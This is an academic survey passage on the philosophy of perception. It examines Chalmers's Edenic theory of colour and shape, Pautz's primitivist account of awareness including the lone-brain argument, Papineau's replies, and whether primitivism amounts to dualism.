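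A more extreme case is someone connected to a computer simulation since birth. Nothing inside the computer needs to be square, but something in it normally causes experiences of squares, and Chalmers thinks these experiences are imperfectly veridical. On his view, a person strapped to a chair could have an accurate experience of walking through Tucson. This is hard to accept, but it follows naturally if matching depends on what normally causes an experience and not on what the cause is like in itself.

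The argument from spatial experience assumes that some things have the shapes we experience. Chalmers denies this mainly because of special relativity. An object is shorter in its direction of motion for an observer it moves past than for someone travelling with it, an effect called Lorentz contraction. If a tomato 8 centimetres across passed the woman at 60 per cent of the speed of light, it would be 6.4 centimetres long in that direction relative to her. The tomato is round in one frame of reference and flattened in another, and physics gives neither frame special status.

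In *Spatial Experience and Special Relativity*, Cutter reconstructs Chalmers's argument and defends the view that things do have Edenic shapes. According to his reconstruction, Chalmers assumes that the only shapes in a relativistic world involve relations to frames of reference. The argument also depends on the claim that the shapes we experience involve no such relation.

A realist could question either claim. The tomato is round in the frame that moves with it, and which frame that is depends only on the tomato's own motion, so its roundness may not require a relation to any other thing. Nor does it follow that the woman's experience presents roundness as independent of frames just because nothing in it seems to concern them. Few people would say that relativity made it an illusion that two bells rang together, even though we once thought of simultaneity as absolute too. Chalmers's case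 against Edenic shapes is therefore weaker than his case against Edenic colours, which also includes the inversion argument.

### Acquaintance with perfect properties

Siegel (2013), in *Are there Edenic grounds of perceptual intentionality?*, doubts that experience acquaints us with perfect properties in the way Chalmers needs. She takes him to hold that someone who experiences the same perfect property twice could know by ideal reflection alone that it was the same. She offers the case of a cyclist as a counterexample.

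A novice cyclist rides along a flat road. She feels the slope through the resistance of the pedals and judges correctly that the road is flat. Later her legs are tired and the pedals feel slightly stiffer. Siegel argues that she may still be experiencing flatness, since more than one degree of resistance can reveal it. But she can't tell whether the road has begun to rise or she is just tired, so it is rational for her to suspend judgement. If so, she experiences the same flatness twice without being able to know that it is the same.

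Chalmers could borrow from his treatment of shadows and explain the difference between the two experiences by saying that the cyclist feels the same perfect flatness together with a different perfect resistance. But Siegel denies that we can separate the feeling of flatness from the feeling of resistance when we perceive a road by pedalling. Chalmers could also say that the cyclist hasn't reflected well enough, though Siegel's explanation, that the cyclist needs more practice on hills, seems more natural. The example does depend on the claim that the cyclist still feels the road as flat. One could object that her experience has become less specific and now presents a slope somewhere between flat and slightly uphill. Siegel answers that learning to judge slopes needn't make the experience itself more specific.

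A parallel case involves number. You might hear six taps in three pairs, then see six flashes in a row, and not know whether there were as many flashes as taps. It is harder to imagine a similar case for colour, in which someone experiences exactly the same primitive red twice but cannot know, even after ideal reflection, that it was the same. The objection is therefore most serious for the claim that sight and touch present the same perfect shapes, which was one of Chalmers's reasons for preferring Edenic content to Fregean content alone.

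### Whether Edenic content affects what we believe

Siegel's other objection is that Edenic content plays too small a role. Suppose that a woman sees a pomegranate and knows that her experience is accurate by ordinary standards. It seems rational for her to believe that the pomegranate has the very properties it looks to have. Chalmers has to deny this, because on his view the pomegranate looks to have primitive redness, and she knows only that it has a property that matches primitive redness.

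If we believe only the Fregean content of our experiences, we constantly disregard how things most directly seem to us. Siegel finds this psychologically implausible, because people have difficulty disbelieving their senses. For example, some people with schizophrenia report that their hallucinated voices are much easier to ignore when medication makes them quieter. Siegel also compares Chalmers's view to older theories on which we perceive mental objects and infer the existence of physical ones. In both cases, what experience most directly presents differs from what we go on to believe.

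*Perception and the Fall from Eden* suggests a reply. The woman can conclude that the tomato is red without taking a position on what redness is. Her experience gives her a reason for the belief, and later discoveries can show which property tomatoes have. Edenic content still has a role, because it determines which primitive property the tomato's real property has to match.

This reply works well for someone who has learned about reflectances and still calls tomatoes red. It is less convincing for a young child, who hasn't learned any of this science and presumably takes the tomato to have exactly the colour she sees. Chalmers argues that even people in Eden would have been disposed to keep trusting their experiences if they had discovered that their world wasn't Edenic. But a disposition to revise a belief in a certain way doesn't show that the original belief was neutral.

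### Grasping a colour that nothing has

If nothing has ever been perfectly red, one might wonder how anyone can know what perfect redness is. Umrao Sethi raises a similar objection to Pautz, arguing that an experience of a colour can let you know what the colour is like only if the colour is actually present in the experience. Chalmers and Pautz both deny that the colour is present, at least as a quality of a tomato or of anything in the mind.

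Chalmers replies that we represent many properties that nothing has, such as being a round square. An opponent might say that we build these from simpler properties that we have encountered. Chalmers then gives causation as a possible example of a simple property or relation that we have never encountered. On one view inspired by David Hume, we experience events as causing one another although there is no causation in the world. This view may be wrong, but it seems coherent, and that is enough for Chalmers to show that representing a simple property doesn't require instances of it.

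However, representing a property is different from knowing what it is like. Someone could have the concept of causation without a vivid grasp of its nature, whereas the woman seems to learn what this red is like from one look at a tomato. Chalmers doesn't claim to explain how she can learn this, but he suspects the explanation lies in the nature of conscious experience. He is open to the idea that having an experience simply consists in bearing a primitive relation to primitive properties.

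Chalmers also allows that there may be no such property as perfect redness. In that case, he says, we could treat Eden as a model of a world, even an impossible one, that our world has to resemble for our experiences to be accurate. This would preserve much of his theory but drop the woman's relation to a property, which representationalism in its simple form requires.

### Whether experience is always wrong

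Pautz and Chalmers describe the tomato in nearly the same way, as having a reflectance but no primitive redness. But Pautz concludes that colour experience is always mistaken, while Chalmers says it is usually accurate in the ordinary sense. He insists that an imperfectly veridical experience is veridical, because that is what we mean by "veridical" when we contrast seeing a tomato with seeing a white ball under a red lamp.

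This difference may be smaller than it looks, because Pautz can also distinguish the tomato from the ball. He can say that the woman's experience is reliable misrepresentation in daylight but unreliable misrepresentation under the lamp. He would deny that this kind of reliability makes the experience accurate. But if the standard of matching comes partly from the people assessing an experience, as Chalmers thinks it may, then it is partly up to us whether to call the experience accurate.

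### Views on which things have primitive colours

Some primitivists think we never left Eden, because they hold that objects really have primitive colours. Chalmers mentions John Campbell, Mark Johnston and Colin McGinn. Campbell and McGinn avoid adding much to the physical world by holding that an object's other properties necessitate its colour. Chalmers replies that we can conceive of objects with the same microphysical properties but no primitive colours, which suggests that the colours are something extra. Johnston seems willing to accept that they are.

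Cutter (2018), in *Paradise regained*, also argues that external objects have sensible qualities that we can't reduce to anything physical. He models his account on Russellian monism, a family of theories of consciousness that start from the idea that physics describes how matter behaves but not its underlying nature. If sensible qualities were based in that underlying nature, it would be less surprising that physicists haven't found them. But the inversion argument would remain, because a realist must still say which colours the apple has.

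Yetter-Chappell, in *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds*, answers that an object has many colours. According to idealism, the physical world consists of experiences. On her version, these experiences exist whether or not any creature has them, and they are not ours or God's. A daffodil looks yellow to her, would look purple to her twin with an inverted spectrum, and has ultraviolet stripes for a bee. All of these colours belong to the daffodil, each from a different perspective, so they don't conflict. When she looks at the flower, a law of nature joins its yellow to her mind, and the same yellow becomes part of both the flower and her mind. When she hallucinates a daffodil, the law produces a new yellow that belongs only to her.

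She argues that a primitivist who believes in a mind-independent physical world can't solve the inversion problem in this way. Choosing one perceiver's colours would be arbitrary, and including everyone's would require perspectives, which in her view require minds. She concedes that this argument is too quick as a reply to Johnston, who treats perspectives as objective features of the world.

Yetter-Chappell argues that if we set aside our commitment to materialism, a theory on which the world is as it seems has an advantage over one on which it isn't. She doesn't claim to have proved idealism. The advantage has to be weighed against her theory's implication that the world is full of experiences that no creature is having, including one for every perspective from which someone could see a daffodil correctly.

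Yetter-Chappell also needs the word "correctly". She builds the world out of experiences that match all possible veridical ones, and she relies on an intuitive grasp of which those are. Without the restriction to veridical experiences, the white ball might count as red from the perspective of the woman looking at it under a red lamp, and Chalmers's worry that nobody could be wrong about colour would return. Chalmers can say that the woman is wrong because the ball lacks the property that normally looks red to her. Yetter-Chappell could use the same test to decide which colours belong to the ball, but she would then be relying on normal causes to settle which experiences are accurate, much as he does.

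## Pautz's primitive awareness relation

Pautz defends the kind of view that Chalmers is open to, on which awareness is a primitive relation. In Pautz's version, the state of the woman's brain determines which sensible properties she is aware of, whatever is going on around her.

This differs from the identity theory, on which her experience is a pattern of firing in her brain. For Pautz, the pattern is enough to give her the experience, but the two are distinct. We could describe the pattern completely by saying which types of neuron fire, when, how strongly and in which direction, without mentioning roundness, but a complete description of her experience would have to include it. A sense-datum theorist would agree, and would add that something round exists in her mind. Pautz thinks she can be aware of roundness even if nothing in her mind, her brain or her kitchen is round.

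Pautz also reverses the tracking theorist's account of how colour experience began. Dretske and Tye think that colours and smells were in the world before animals, and that brains evolved to detect them. According to Pautz, brains evolved to make animals aware of colours, smells and pains that had never belonged to anything, because this awareness was useful. He allows that shapes may be an exception, since awareness of things' real shapes would have helped our ancestors survive.

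But Pautz also sees a difficulty for internalists who think that tomatoes really are round. If awareness of shapes doesn't depend on any link to the shapes of things, it looks like a lucky coincidence that we experience the shapes things have. Natural selection may not explain the match, because it favours brain states for their effects on behaviour, and the woman's neurons would presumably have curved her fingers around the tomato in the same way even if they had made her aware of squareness. Chalmers avoids the difficulty by denying that anything has the shapes we experience.

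### What "consciousness-first" adds

Pautz calls an approach consciousness-first if it uses consciousness to explain other things, such as thought, rationality and value, rather than explaining consciousness in terms of them. Someone could accept a primitive awareness relation without taking this approach. They might think that awareness is irreducible but that the ability to think is independent of it.

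For Dretske and Tye, the woman's visual state counts as an experience partly because it is available to guide thought and rational action. To avoid circularity, they need an account of thought and reasons that doesn't mention consciousness. Pautz finds it implausible that there is such an account. He doesn't define awareness in terms of thought, so he can say that being aware of roundness enables the woman to think about it and gives her a reason to believe that something round is there.

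Pautz illustrates this with Charles Bonnet syndrome, which causes vivid visual hallucinations. Suppose a patient hallucinates an intricate shape that she could never have imagined unaided. While the hallucination lasts, she can wonder whether anything has that shape. Nothing in her brain or surroundings has it, so he concludes that her experience of the shape explains her new ability to think about it.

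The example is persuasive, but a tracking theorist can accept much of it, since the patient's state could be built from states that track simpler shapes. The example also concerns only thoughts about sensible properties. It is less obvious that a person's ability to think about prime numbers or inflation comes from anything she has experienced.

### A brain that formed by chance

Pautz begins his main argument against reducing awareness by asking how much of the woman's head we could remove without removing her tomato experience. We could remove her eyes, because direct stimulation of her visual cortex might produce the same experience. We could also remove the nerves that control her muscles, because a completely paralysed person can still have it. Let N be the state of whatever remains. Internalists think N is enough for the experience. Block tentatively suggests that N involves both feedback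 loops and connections between the cortex and the upper brain stem.

Pautz then imagines that a duplicate of only this part of her brain comes into existence by chance and happens to be in N for five minutes. It has no senses, no body, no ancestors and no contact with anything else. The argument runs as follows:

1. Phenomenal internalism is true, so the lone brain has the woman's tomato experience.
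2. Necessarily, anyone who has that experience has an experience that matches the world only if something round is present.
3. So the lone brain bears the awareness relation to roundness.
4. The lone brain bears no physical relation to roundness that could be the awareness relation.
5. So the awareness relation is not physical.

Pautz uses the argument to show that if internalism is true, awareness is irreducible. This result is unwelcome to identity theorists, who consider their theory thoroughly physical. Even if the woman's experience is a neural state, they still have to say what relation connects her to roundness. Block has accepted that internalists must recognise an irreducible relation of representation. Speaks agrees that the identity theory has this surprising consequence, but he doesn't regard it as an immediate objection.

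### Whether the lone brain would experience anything

Tracking theorists reject the opening premise, because the lone brain's states have no function of indicating anything. Tye has even suggested that we can know by reflection alone that such a brain would have no experiences. Pautz replies that we can never work out by reflection alone, from a purely physical description of a case, whether experience is present.

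Pautz himself supports the premise with the evidence about similarity, which concerns colours, smells, sounds, tastes and pains. He acknowledges that this evidence is weaker for shape and size. If one line looks twice as long as another, the length the brain state has the function of indicating is normally twice as great too. He moves from colour to shape by arguing that we can't experience a colour without experiencing it as extended and located, so whatever determines our experience of colour should also determine our experience of shape.

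Someone could accept that brain processing helps determine which colour and shape a person experiences, but deny that a brain with no connection to any world would experience anything. Dalbey and Saad's structure-matching theory has this result, because it requires a brain state to track some broad property before its structure can select a specific one. The Maxwell case doesn't require anything as strong as internalism, but it rules out only tracking relations. The lone-brain case would rule out many more physical relations, but Pautz needs a more controversial premise to use it.

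### Whether awareness is a relation to a property

The second premise relies on a notion of matching that applies to hallucination as well as perception. If a tomato happened to be on the table exactly where the feverish woman hallucinated one, her experience would in a sense match the scene.

Kriegel and Mendelovici accept this premise but object to the next step. They don't believe in abstract objects, including properties that nothing has. In their view, having an experience as of something round doesn't consist in standing in a relation to roundness. If they are right, internalists have no such relation to reduce.

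Pautz replies that the argument doesn't require experience to be relational by its nature. Suppose there are round things somewhere in the lone brain's universe, too far away to affect it. Then roundness exists even by Kriegel and Mendelovici's standards, and the brain's experience matches the world only if something has that property. So the brain is related to roundness, whatever the experience consists in.

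A more extreme nominalist could say that there are no properties, only individual things. In reply, Pautz imagines that a tomato happens to be in front of the lone brain. The brain's experience would then be accurate of the tomato, but not of a box. So the brain would stand in a relation to a concrete object it has never interacted with, and tracking can't explain this relation either.

A nominalist might answer that the relation holds because of two separate facts, one about the brain's experience and one about the tomato, just as two people are the same height because of how tall each is. But if the experience is only a pattern of neural firing, denying that roundness exists doesn't explain what makes the experience accurate with respect to round things and not square ones.

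### The search for a physical relation

The lone brain doesn't track anything now, and it is hard to appeal to what it would track, because that depends on how it is connected. If someone connected it to human eyes in the normal way, N would respond to round things, but with different connections N would respond to triangles. The brain has no history or species to make one set of connections the right one.

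A theorist could choose humans as the standard and say that the brain is aware of whatever N tracks in actual humans. Pautz calls this absurdly chauvinistic, because human wiring would then determine what pigeons experience. The lone brain's ability to think about roundness would also depend on a species in another possible world. If it turned out that we had always been brains in vats, so that the human species was an illusion, the theory would imply that we had never had an experience as of anything round.

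Other theories of representation appeal to behaviour. Gareth Evans held that an experience gets its spatial content from its links to what the perceiver does. When the woman is in N, she is disposed to reach for something round, and to draw a circle if asked what she sees. But the lone brain has no such dispositions. Pautz points out that it would do nothing if you threw a tomato at it.

The remaining proposal defines awareness with a list. We could say that *x* is aware of *y* if and only if *x* is in N and *y* is roundness, or *x* is in N₁ and *y* is squareness, or *x* is in N₂ and *y* is movement to the left, and so on for every brain state that goes with an experience. The list defines a physical relation, and the lone brain stands in that relation to roundness. Hartry Field considered and rejected a similar definition of reference, on which a word refers to an object if and only if the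 word is "France" and the object is France, or the word is "Eiffel Tower" and the object is the Eiffel Tower, and so on.

Pautz has two main objections to the list. The first is that it covers only the brain states and sensible properties of actual creatures, but there could be creatures with quite different nervous systems who are aware of properties that no actual creature experiences. The second is that there are many such lists, and some of them agree about every human brain state but disagree about an alien's. The alien might be aware of shapes and colours on one list and of completely different properties on another. Our use of the word "aware" doesn't select one list over the others, so there would be no fact about what the alien is aware of, or what it is like to be the alien.

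Some physicalists might accept a little indeterminacy about aliens, but this would be a lot. Pautz challenges internalists who still hope for a reduction to offer even a toy definition that gives the right result for the lone brain. The premise doesn't rule out such a definition, but it puts the burden on these internalists to find one.

### Whether the experience is spatial by its nature

In *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021), David Papineau rejects representationalism altogether. He holds that a conscious experience is an intrinsic property of the person who has it, and represents things only because of how it happens to be connected with her surroundings. If physicalism is true, which he doesn't assume in the book, the woman's tomato experience is a neural property.

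In *An Argument against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience*, Pautz (2023) claims that a correct definition of what it is to have an experience of an orange moving slowly to the right will contain the words "round" and "moving to the right". Similarly, nobody could say what it is to be the Japanese flag without mentioning a round red area at its centre. A definition of a neural property in terms of neurons and firing rates contains no such words, so the experience can't be a neural property. Pautz thinks the claim about the orange is as obvious as the claim about the flag, and that we should give it up only for a very strong reason.

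Papineau argues from the fact that the woman's experience of the tomato has causes and effects. If having the experience consisted in representing something, it would consist in a relation to an abstract object, such as the property of roundness. He argues that such a relation can't cause anything, because abstract objects are outside space and time.

Pautz replies that awareness may count as a cause because it depends on the neural state that moves the woman's arm. Philosophers often defend other high-level causes in this way. He also says he is open to a nominalist version of representationalism, on which representing that something is round doesn't involve a relation to an abstract object.

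Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, is not persuaded by either reply. He says none of the other causes that scientists have discovered involve relations of this kind. Physicists describe an object's mass by relating it to a number, but the mass does the causing, not its relation to the number. He also doubts that anything could represent something as round without determining a proposition, a property or at least a condition for being true.

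The comparison with mass is apt, because Pautz also thinks that a non-relational state, the neural one, underlies the woman's awareness. Whether awareness is then a further cause depends on how broad our account of causation is, and neither philosopher settles this. The nominalist reply conflicts with Pautz's claim, made in discussing Kriegel and Mendelovici, that the tomato experience necessarily involves a relation to roundness, even if nothing is round. If he gave up this claim, he would have to base the argument from the lone brain on the brain's relations to concrete things, such as a tomato that happens to be in front of it.

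Papineau admits that his view conflicts with common sense, but he thinks common sense is unreliable about experience. If a box looks further away than an orange, it isn't obvious that one part of the experience is further away than the other. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, yet a coin that exactly covers it at arm's length in one position also covers it in the other, and the coin seems to stay the same size. These examples count against the view that experiences themselves have shapes and sizes. Papineau recognises that Pautz doesn't hold that view, but adds that Pautz also departs from common sense by denying that roundness is literally present in the experience.

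Pautz seems to have a stronger argument than Papineau on this point. When someone hallucinates an orange, it is natural to say that something round at least *appears* to be there, and Pautz's theory preserves this. On Papineau's theory, the experience would have been the same even if it had not presented anything as round. Pautz takes Papineau to be suggesting that we confuse what causes the experience with what it consists in. He replies that if objects of various shapes regularly gave us headaches, we wouldn't conclude that those shapes were part of what it is to have a headache.

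Papineau also has to explain why the lone brain would be mistaken about its surroundings. Mendelovici raises a similar question about a brain connected to a computer. Papineau shares her intuition that this brain is wrong about something, and says that naturalist theories of representation can accommodate the intuition in various ways. It is harder to see how they could do so for a brain that has never been connected to anything.

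Papineau's most serious complaint is that Pautz avoids his arguments only by refusing to explain what awareness is. He grants that the view is coherent but calls it "explanatorily empty" and its relation of representation "a kind of magic". In 2014 he told Pautz that he would rather deny that experience is spatial by its nature than accept an irreducible relation. Pautz thinks this is the wrong choice, because we have better reason to believe that experiences present shapes than that every property is identical to a physical one. A philosopher could agree with Pautz and still want to know why a brain state makes us aware of one shape rather than another.

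### Why this firing pattern and this shape

Pautz concedes that the connection looks completely arbitrary. Nothing about N in itself seems to suit it to roundness rather than squareness, and Pautz can't appeal to a link with round things, as the tracking theorist does. It is also unclear why N should make the woman aware of red at one particular place in front of her, or why it should make anyone aware of anything when the states of a car engine, or of the earliest stages of vision, do not.

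Pautz suggests that the connections may look arbitrary only because we know so little about the brain. If we discovered a systematic rule linking patterns of firing with sensible properties, we could look at the lone brain and work out which shapes it was experiencing. Neuroscientists have already had some success in working out what people see from recordings of their brains, but they do this by first finding out which recordings go with which sights. A rule derived in this way would let us predict what the woman experiences but wouldn't explain why she experiences it.

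A systematic rule might also weaken the argument from the lone brain. If a rule assigned roundness to N, we could define a relation that holds between a subject and a property whenever the rule assigns that property to the subject's brain state. The lone brain would bear this relation to roundness. If the rule were simple and used only physical terms, the relation would be physical and wouldn't be a mere list. A simpler rule would therefore make Pautz's view look less arbitrary, but it would also make it easier to identify awareness with a physical relation.

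Pautz could reply that a rule for human brains wouldn't cover every possible creature, and he does deny that there is a general rule that would. The arbitrariness would then return for creatures unlike us. He could also say that two relations may always go together without being identical. That is true, but he would need another reason to think awareness is the extra relation.

### Combinations that never appear together

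Why some experiences are impossible, such as an experience of something as both spherical and cubical, is as much a puzzle for Pautz as for tracking theorists. He calls the restrictions that rule them out laws of appearance. Other laws are that nothing looks red without looking extended, and that nothing looks red or green without looking one or the other in particular. The laws seem to hold for any possible perceiver.

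These laws are puzzling if, as Pautz thinks, experience is like belief. You can believe that a ball in the next room is either red or green without having any view about which. Some philosophers even believe that there are round squares. It is then unclear why a badly damaged brain couldn't make someone experience a surface as round and square. A primitive relation seems especially unsuited to explaining this, because it has no hidden structure that could exclude some combinations and allow others.

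The waterfall illusion may look like an exception. If you stare at a waterfall and then at a rock, the rock seems to stay in place while something seems to move upwards. According to Pautz, you experience the rock as still and something in the same region as moving, without experiencing them as the same thing. That experience could be accurate if an invisible object were moving past the rock.

Sense-datum theorists can explain some of the laws. On their view, a surface could look both round and square only if a sense-datum were both round and square, which is impossible. But they can't explain why nobody is aware of a sense-datum's colour without its extent. A sense-datum would also have the property of being produced by a certain brain process, and they can't explain why we are aware of its colour but never of that property. So Pautz doesn't think the laws favour their theory over his.

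One response is to deny that the laws hold for every possible perceiver. Pautz reports that Speaks and Block deny this of some laws, and so allow that a surface could look pure red and pure yellow all over, or both round and square. Block suggests that we think these experiences impossible because the human visual system never produces them, which makes them hard to imagine. Pautz replies that we also find it hard to imagine seeing certain very unusual shapes that nobody has ever seen, yet we don't doubt that someone could see them.

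The experimental reports of reddish green give Speaks and Block some support, since most people can't imagine that combination either. If other laws have exceptions too, Pautz can explain those laws as he explains ordinary facts about what we see, by saying that human brains are seldom or never in the states that would make us aware of the combinations they rule out. If the laws hold for every possible perceiver, he may have to accept them as basic necessities that his theory doesn't explain.

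## Is the primitivist view a form of dualism?

Pautz denies that awareness is a physical relation, but he thinks a person's brain state determines which properties she is aware of. Whether this makes him a dualist depends on how the brain state and the awareness are connected. The relevant kind of dualism is property dualism, the view that people have some nonphysical properties or relations but no souls.

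Both sides accept a minimal claim, which Pautz calls the dependence claim. Given the actual laws of nature, a complete physical duplicate of the woman, with a duplicate tomato, kitchen and ancestors, would be aware of the same red and the same roundness. This claim is weaker than phenomenal internalism because the two women are alike in their surroundings and histories as well as internally. Dretske can therefore accept it, even though he denies that Swampman has experiences.

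The tracking theorist can explain the dependence claim in two steps. The two women stand in all the same physical relations, so they track the same properties. If awareness is tracking, they are also aware of the same properties. There is then only one relation, so it makes no sense to ask why tracking and awareness always go together. Similarly, we can ask why we should believe that water is H2O, but not why water is always found with H2O. For this reason, Pautz calls identities "explanation stoppers".

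Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, illustrates the appeal of such explanations with an example from David Lewis. Light and dark pixels on a grid may form a face. Once the pixels are in place, the face is there too, and we don't need a law of nature to connect them. According to the reductionist, awareness is built up from physical facts in the same way.

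### Laws that connect brain states with awareness

A primitivist can't explain the dependence claim by an identity. Pautz describes two alternatives, one dualist and one that he calls emergent materialism.

The dualist appeals to psychophysical laws, which link brain states with awareness of particular properties. One such law might be that anyone in N, the relevant state of the woman's brain, is aware of red and roundness. The laws are basic (nothing else explains them) and contingent (they might not have held). So there could have been a zombie, someone physically just like the woman who had no experiences at all.

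The emergent materialist holds that N grounds the woman's awareness of red and roundness. Nobody could be in N without being aware of them, so zombies are impossible. But awareness is not identical to N or to anything else physical. Grounding laws, which hold necessarily, replace the dualist's contingent laws. Pautz suggests that these laws might be systematic: being in brain state B would ground awareness of the property f(B), where the function f assigns sensible properties to brain states. In *New Arguments for an Emergentist Theory of Consciousness*, Pautz (2017) says that on his view something happens in sufficiently complex brains that is unlike what happens in the rest of nature.

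Although Pautz is a primitivist, he finds both kinds of law unattractive. He calls the dualist's laws "nomological danglers", because they are additional to the basic laws of physics, and the emergent materialist's laws "grounding danglers". He objects that there would be a huge number of them and that nothing more basic would explain any of them. He does not object that we could discover them only by observation, since the same is true of the fact that water is H2O.

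Making the laws necessary doesn't remove the need for an explanation. Suppose someone claimed that each of us is a simple soul, wholly distinct from the body, but that the body necessarily grounds the soul. We would find this mystifying. Pautz thinks it is just as puzzling that a brain state necessitates a relation distinct from everything physical.

If the woman can distinguish a million shades and each needs its own law, there are a million laws for colour alone. A single systematic function could replace them all, but nobody has found one yet. A dualist could also use such a function, so it gives us no reason to prefer grounding laws to contingent ones.

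Pautz also mentions an argument from the universe just after the Big Bang, when everything presumably had only physical properties and properties built up from them. A reductionist can say that this has been true ever since, but a primitivist has to say when the first property of another kind appeared. The primitivist could reply that the laws held from the beginning, but there were no brains for them to apply to. This reply is consistent, though it leaves open which of our ancestors was the first to be aware of anything.

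Some primitivists need still more laws. Colin McGinn thinks that things have the primitive colours they normally appear to have, so he needs laws connecting the tomato's effects on perceivers with its redness, as well as laws connecting brains with awareness. Pautz doesn't need the laws about redness, because he thinks nothing has primitive colours. His primitive colours therefore don't add any non-physical features to tomatoes or brains, and so don't make him a dualist. The question of dualism arises instead from the awareness relation, because people really do stand in it.

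### Whether necessity is enough for physicalism

Pautz compares emergent materialism with G. E. Moore's view of goodness. Moore held that goodness is a simple property that we can't define in natural terms, but that two situations exactly alike in every natural respect must be equally good. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon similarly think that being a reason for something is a primitive relation, but Pautz finds it natural to add that other facts always ground our reasons. For example, the fact that a stove is hot may ground your reason not to touch it.

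Whether emergent materialism counts as physicalism depends on how we define physicalism. It can be defined as the claim that everything supervenes on the physical, so that an exact physical duplicate of our world couldn't differ from it in any other respect. A stricter definition is that everything reduces to the physical, so that all properties and relations in our world are identical to physical ones or to ones built up from them.

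| | Are zombies possible? | Physicalism as supervenience | Physicalism as reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracking view** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Emergent materialism** | No | Yes | No |
| **Property dualism** | Yes | No | No |

Pautz says in *A Simple View of Consciousness* that emergent materialism and property dualism differ "only modally", that is, only about what is possible. Both add the same relation to the world. We couldn't tell them apart by observation, since on both views everyone in our world who is in N is aware of red and roundness.

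Moore's view suggests that supervenience isn't enough for physicalism. Philosophers regard him as a leading opponent of ethical naturalism, even though he thought goodness supervenes on natural facts. By the same standard, an emergent materialist is an opponent of physicalism.

An emergent materialist might prefer a third definition, on which physicalism is the claim that the physical grounds everything else. But it is unclear whether the grounding laws meet this condition. If they are basic, some of the most basic facts about the world are about awareness. The emergent materialist could say that only particular facts, such as the fact that this woman is now aware of red, need a physical ground. The view would then count as physicalist under the narrower definition, but it would have just as many unexplained laws.

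Even if we accept the weaker definition, we need a reason to think that awareness supervenes on the physical. Moore had such a reason in the case of goodness, because we can't conceive of two situations that are alike in every natural respect but not equally good. Nor can we conceive of a world physically just like ours that lacks Everest. But we do seem able to conceive of zombies, so Moore's reason doesn't apply to awareness.

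Pautz concludes that the only way to show that consciousness supervenes is to show that it reduces. A reductionist who argues that awareness is tracking can infer that zombies are impossible, even if they seem conceivable. A primitivist can't make this inference. Pautz considers the argument that awareness probably supervenes because every other familiar property does, but replies that it isn't clear that colours, sounds and tastes do.

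Given primitivism, he prefers dualism to emergent materialism in this chapter, partly because zombies seem possible. By 2017 he described himself as neutral between the two. The chapter gives good reason to doubt that emergent materialism is better supported than dualism. The emergent materialist can insist that conceivability is a poor guide to possibility, but still needs a reason to believe that zombies are impossible.

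### Chalmers and Russellian monism

Chalmers's Edenic theory concerns the content of experience and doesn't by itself settle whether awareness is physical. He defends a form of dualism on other grounds in *The Conscious Mind*, where he argues that almost everything supervenes logically on the physical but consciousness does not. He calls his position "naturalistic dualism". It is naturalistic because laws of nature connect consciousness with the physical world.

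In *Against the Middle Ground*, Cutter lists Chalmers among the philosophers who have more recently embraced Russellian monism. Russellian monists think that consciousness, or something from which it arises, belongs to the underlying nature of matter, which physics does not describe. On this view, a zombie world could match ours in everything physics describes but differ in the underlying nature of matter. So whether Russellian monism counts as physicalism depends on whether that underlying nature counts as physical.

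Cutter argues that Russellian monism is unstable. Many people adopt it because they find the usual arguments against physicalism convincing, such as the argument from the conceivability of zombies. He thinks similar arguments count against it too, and that these people should therefore become dualists.

Primitivists about awareness also face the more specific difficulty of explaining why N makes the woman aware of red rather than green. Even if the particles in her brain have some underlying nature connected with consciousness, this doesn't explain why she is aware of that color. A Russellian monist would need to derive her relation to red from facts about the particles, or else accept further basic laws.

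### The significance argument

Pautz's significance argument is meant to show that we should accept primitivism despite its complexity. He claims that awareness is unlike any relation that isn't a form of awareness, that it gives us reasons for belief, and that it enables us to think about particular qualities. He uses cases in which several physical relations are almost equally good candidates for awareness to argue that a tracking theorist can't explain these facts.

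One case is Black-and-White Earth, where every object has a smaller object inside it. The outer objects are black, grey or white, and the inner ones are red, reddish orange or green. A very fast chemical process links the two colours, so changing either one changes the other. Mary, who lives there, is looking at a black rock with a red rock inside it. Both colours help cause her visual state, but she sees only black.

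This is another instance of the distance problem. Pautz grants for the sake of argument that tracking theorists can solve it. Suppose they find a relation, which he calls tracking-17, that Mary bears to the outer black and not to the inner red. There will also be a nearly identical relation, tracking-18, that she bears to the inner red. It might have the same definition with one more step in the causal chain. If awareness is tracking-17, the argument continues as follows:

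1. Mary's relation to black, of which she is aware, is almost exactly like her relation to red, of which she is not aware at all.
2. If tracking-17 gives her reasons for beliefs about black, then tracking-18 should give her similar reasons for beliefs about red, because a tiny difference between two relations can't make a huge difference to the reasons they provide.
3. But she has no such reasons for beliefs about red, so awareness is not tracking-17.

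Pautz finds the first consequence absurd enough to refute the tracking view by itself. He compares it with the claim that pure red is intrinsically very similar to the note middle C. But tracking theorists have already accepted that the nature of awareness isn't obvious to the person who has it. They could add that being aware of a colour and not being aware of it can seem utterly different even if the underlying relations are similar.

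The point about reasons is harder to answer. A tracking theorist might say that only tracking-17 makes a colour available to thought, but Pautz defines tracking-18 so that it involves a parallel kind of access. Geoff Lee argues that reductionists should accept that some states that aren't experiences matter as much for knowledge and value as experiences do. According to Pautz, Lee compares only different subjects, such as a human and an unconscious robot. It is much less plausible that Mary has equally good reasons for beliefs about a colour she can't see.

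A second case concerns what a person's experience is like. Mary's parents come from different populations. Brain state B normally tracked yellow things in her mother's population and blue things in her father's. Mary is in B while hallucinating. What colour is she aware of?

On the tracking view, there may seem to be no fact about whether Mary's experience is yellowish or bluish. Cian Dorr suggested to Pautz that this might not be so strange, because the physical facts about Mary are ordinary. Pautz replies that it is still absurd to say that nothing settles what her experience is like. A tracking theorist could instead identify awareness with a more specific relation, such as being in a state that normally tracks a property in one's mother's population. But there is no apparent reason why mothers should matter more than fathers. So the tracking view may also need arbitrary-looking connections,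 which Pautz calls "exquisite identities".

Primitivists can say that B determines the colour by itself, whatever Mary's ancestors saw. They can also say that only awareness gives us reasons, because it is unlike any tracking relation. Pautz adds that beliefs are by nature sensitive to reasons, which explains why Mary's thoughts are about the colour she is aware of.

However, this explanation assumes much of what it was supposed to explain. Pautz says that awareness gives us reasons by its nature and that this has no further explanation. He also concedes that primitivism doesn't entail that awareness is unique, since there could be a similar primitive relation that isn't a form of awareness.

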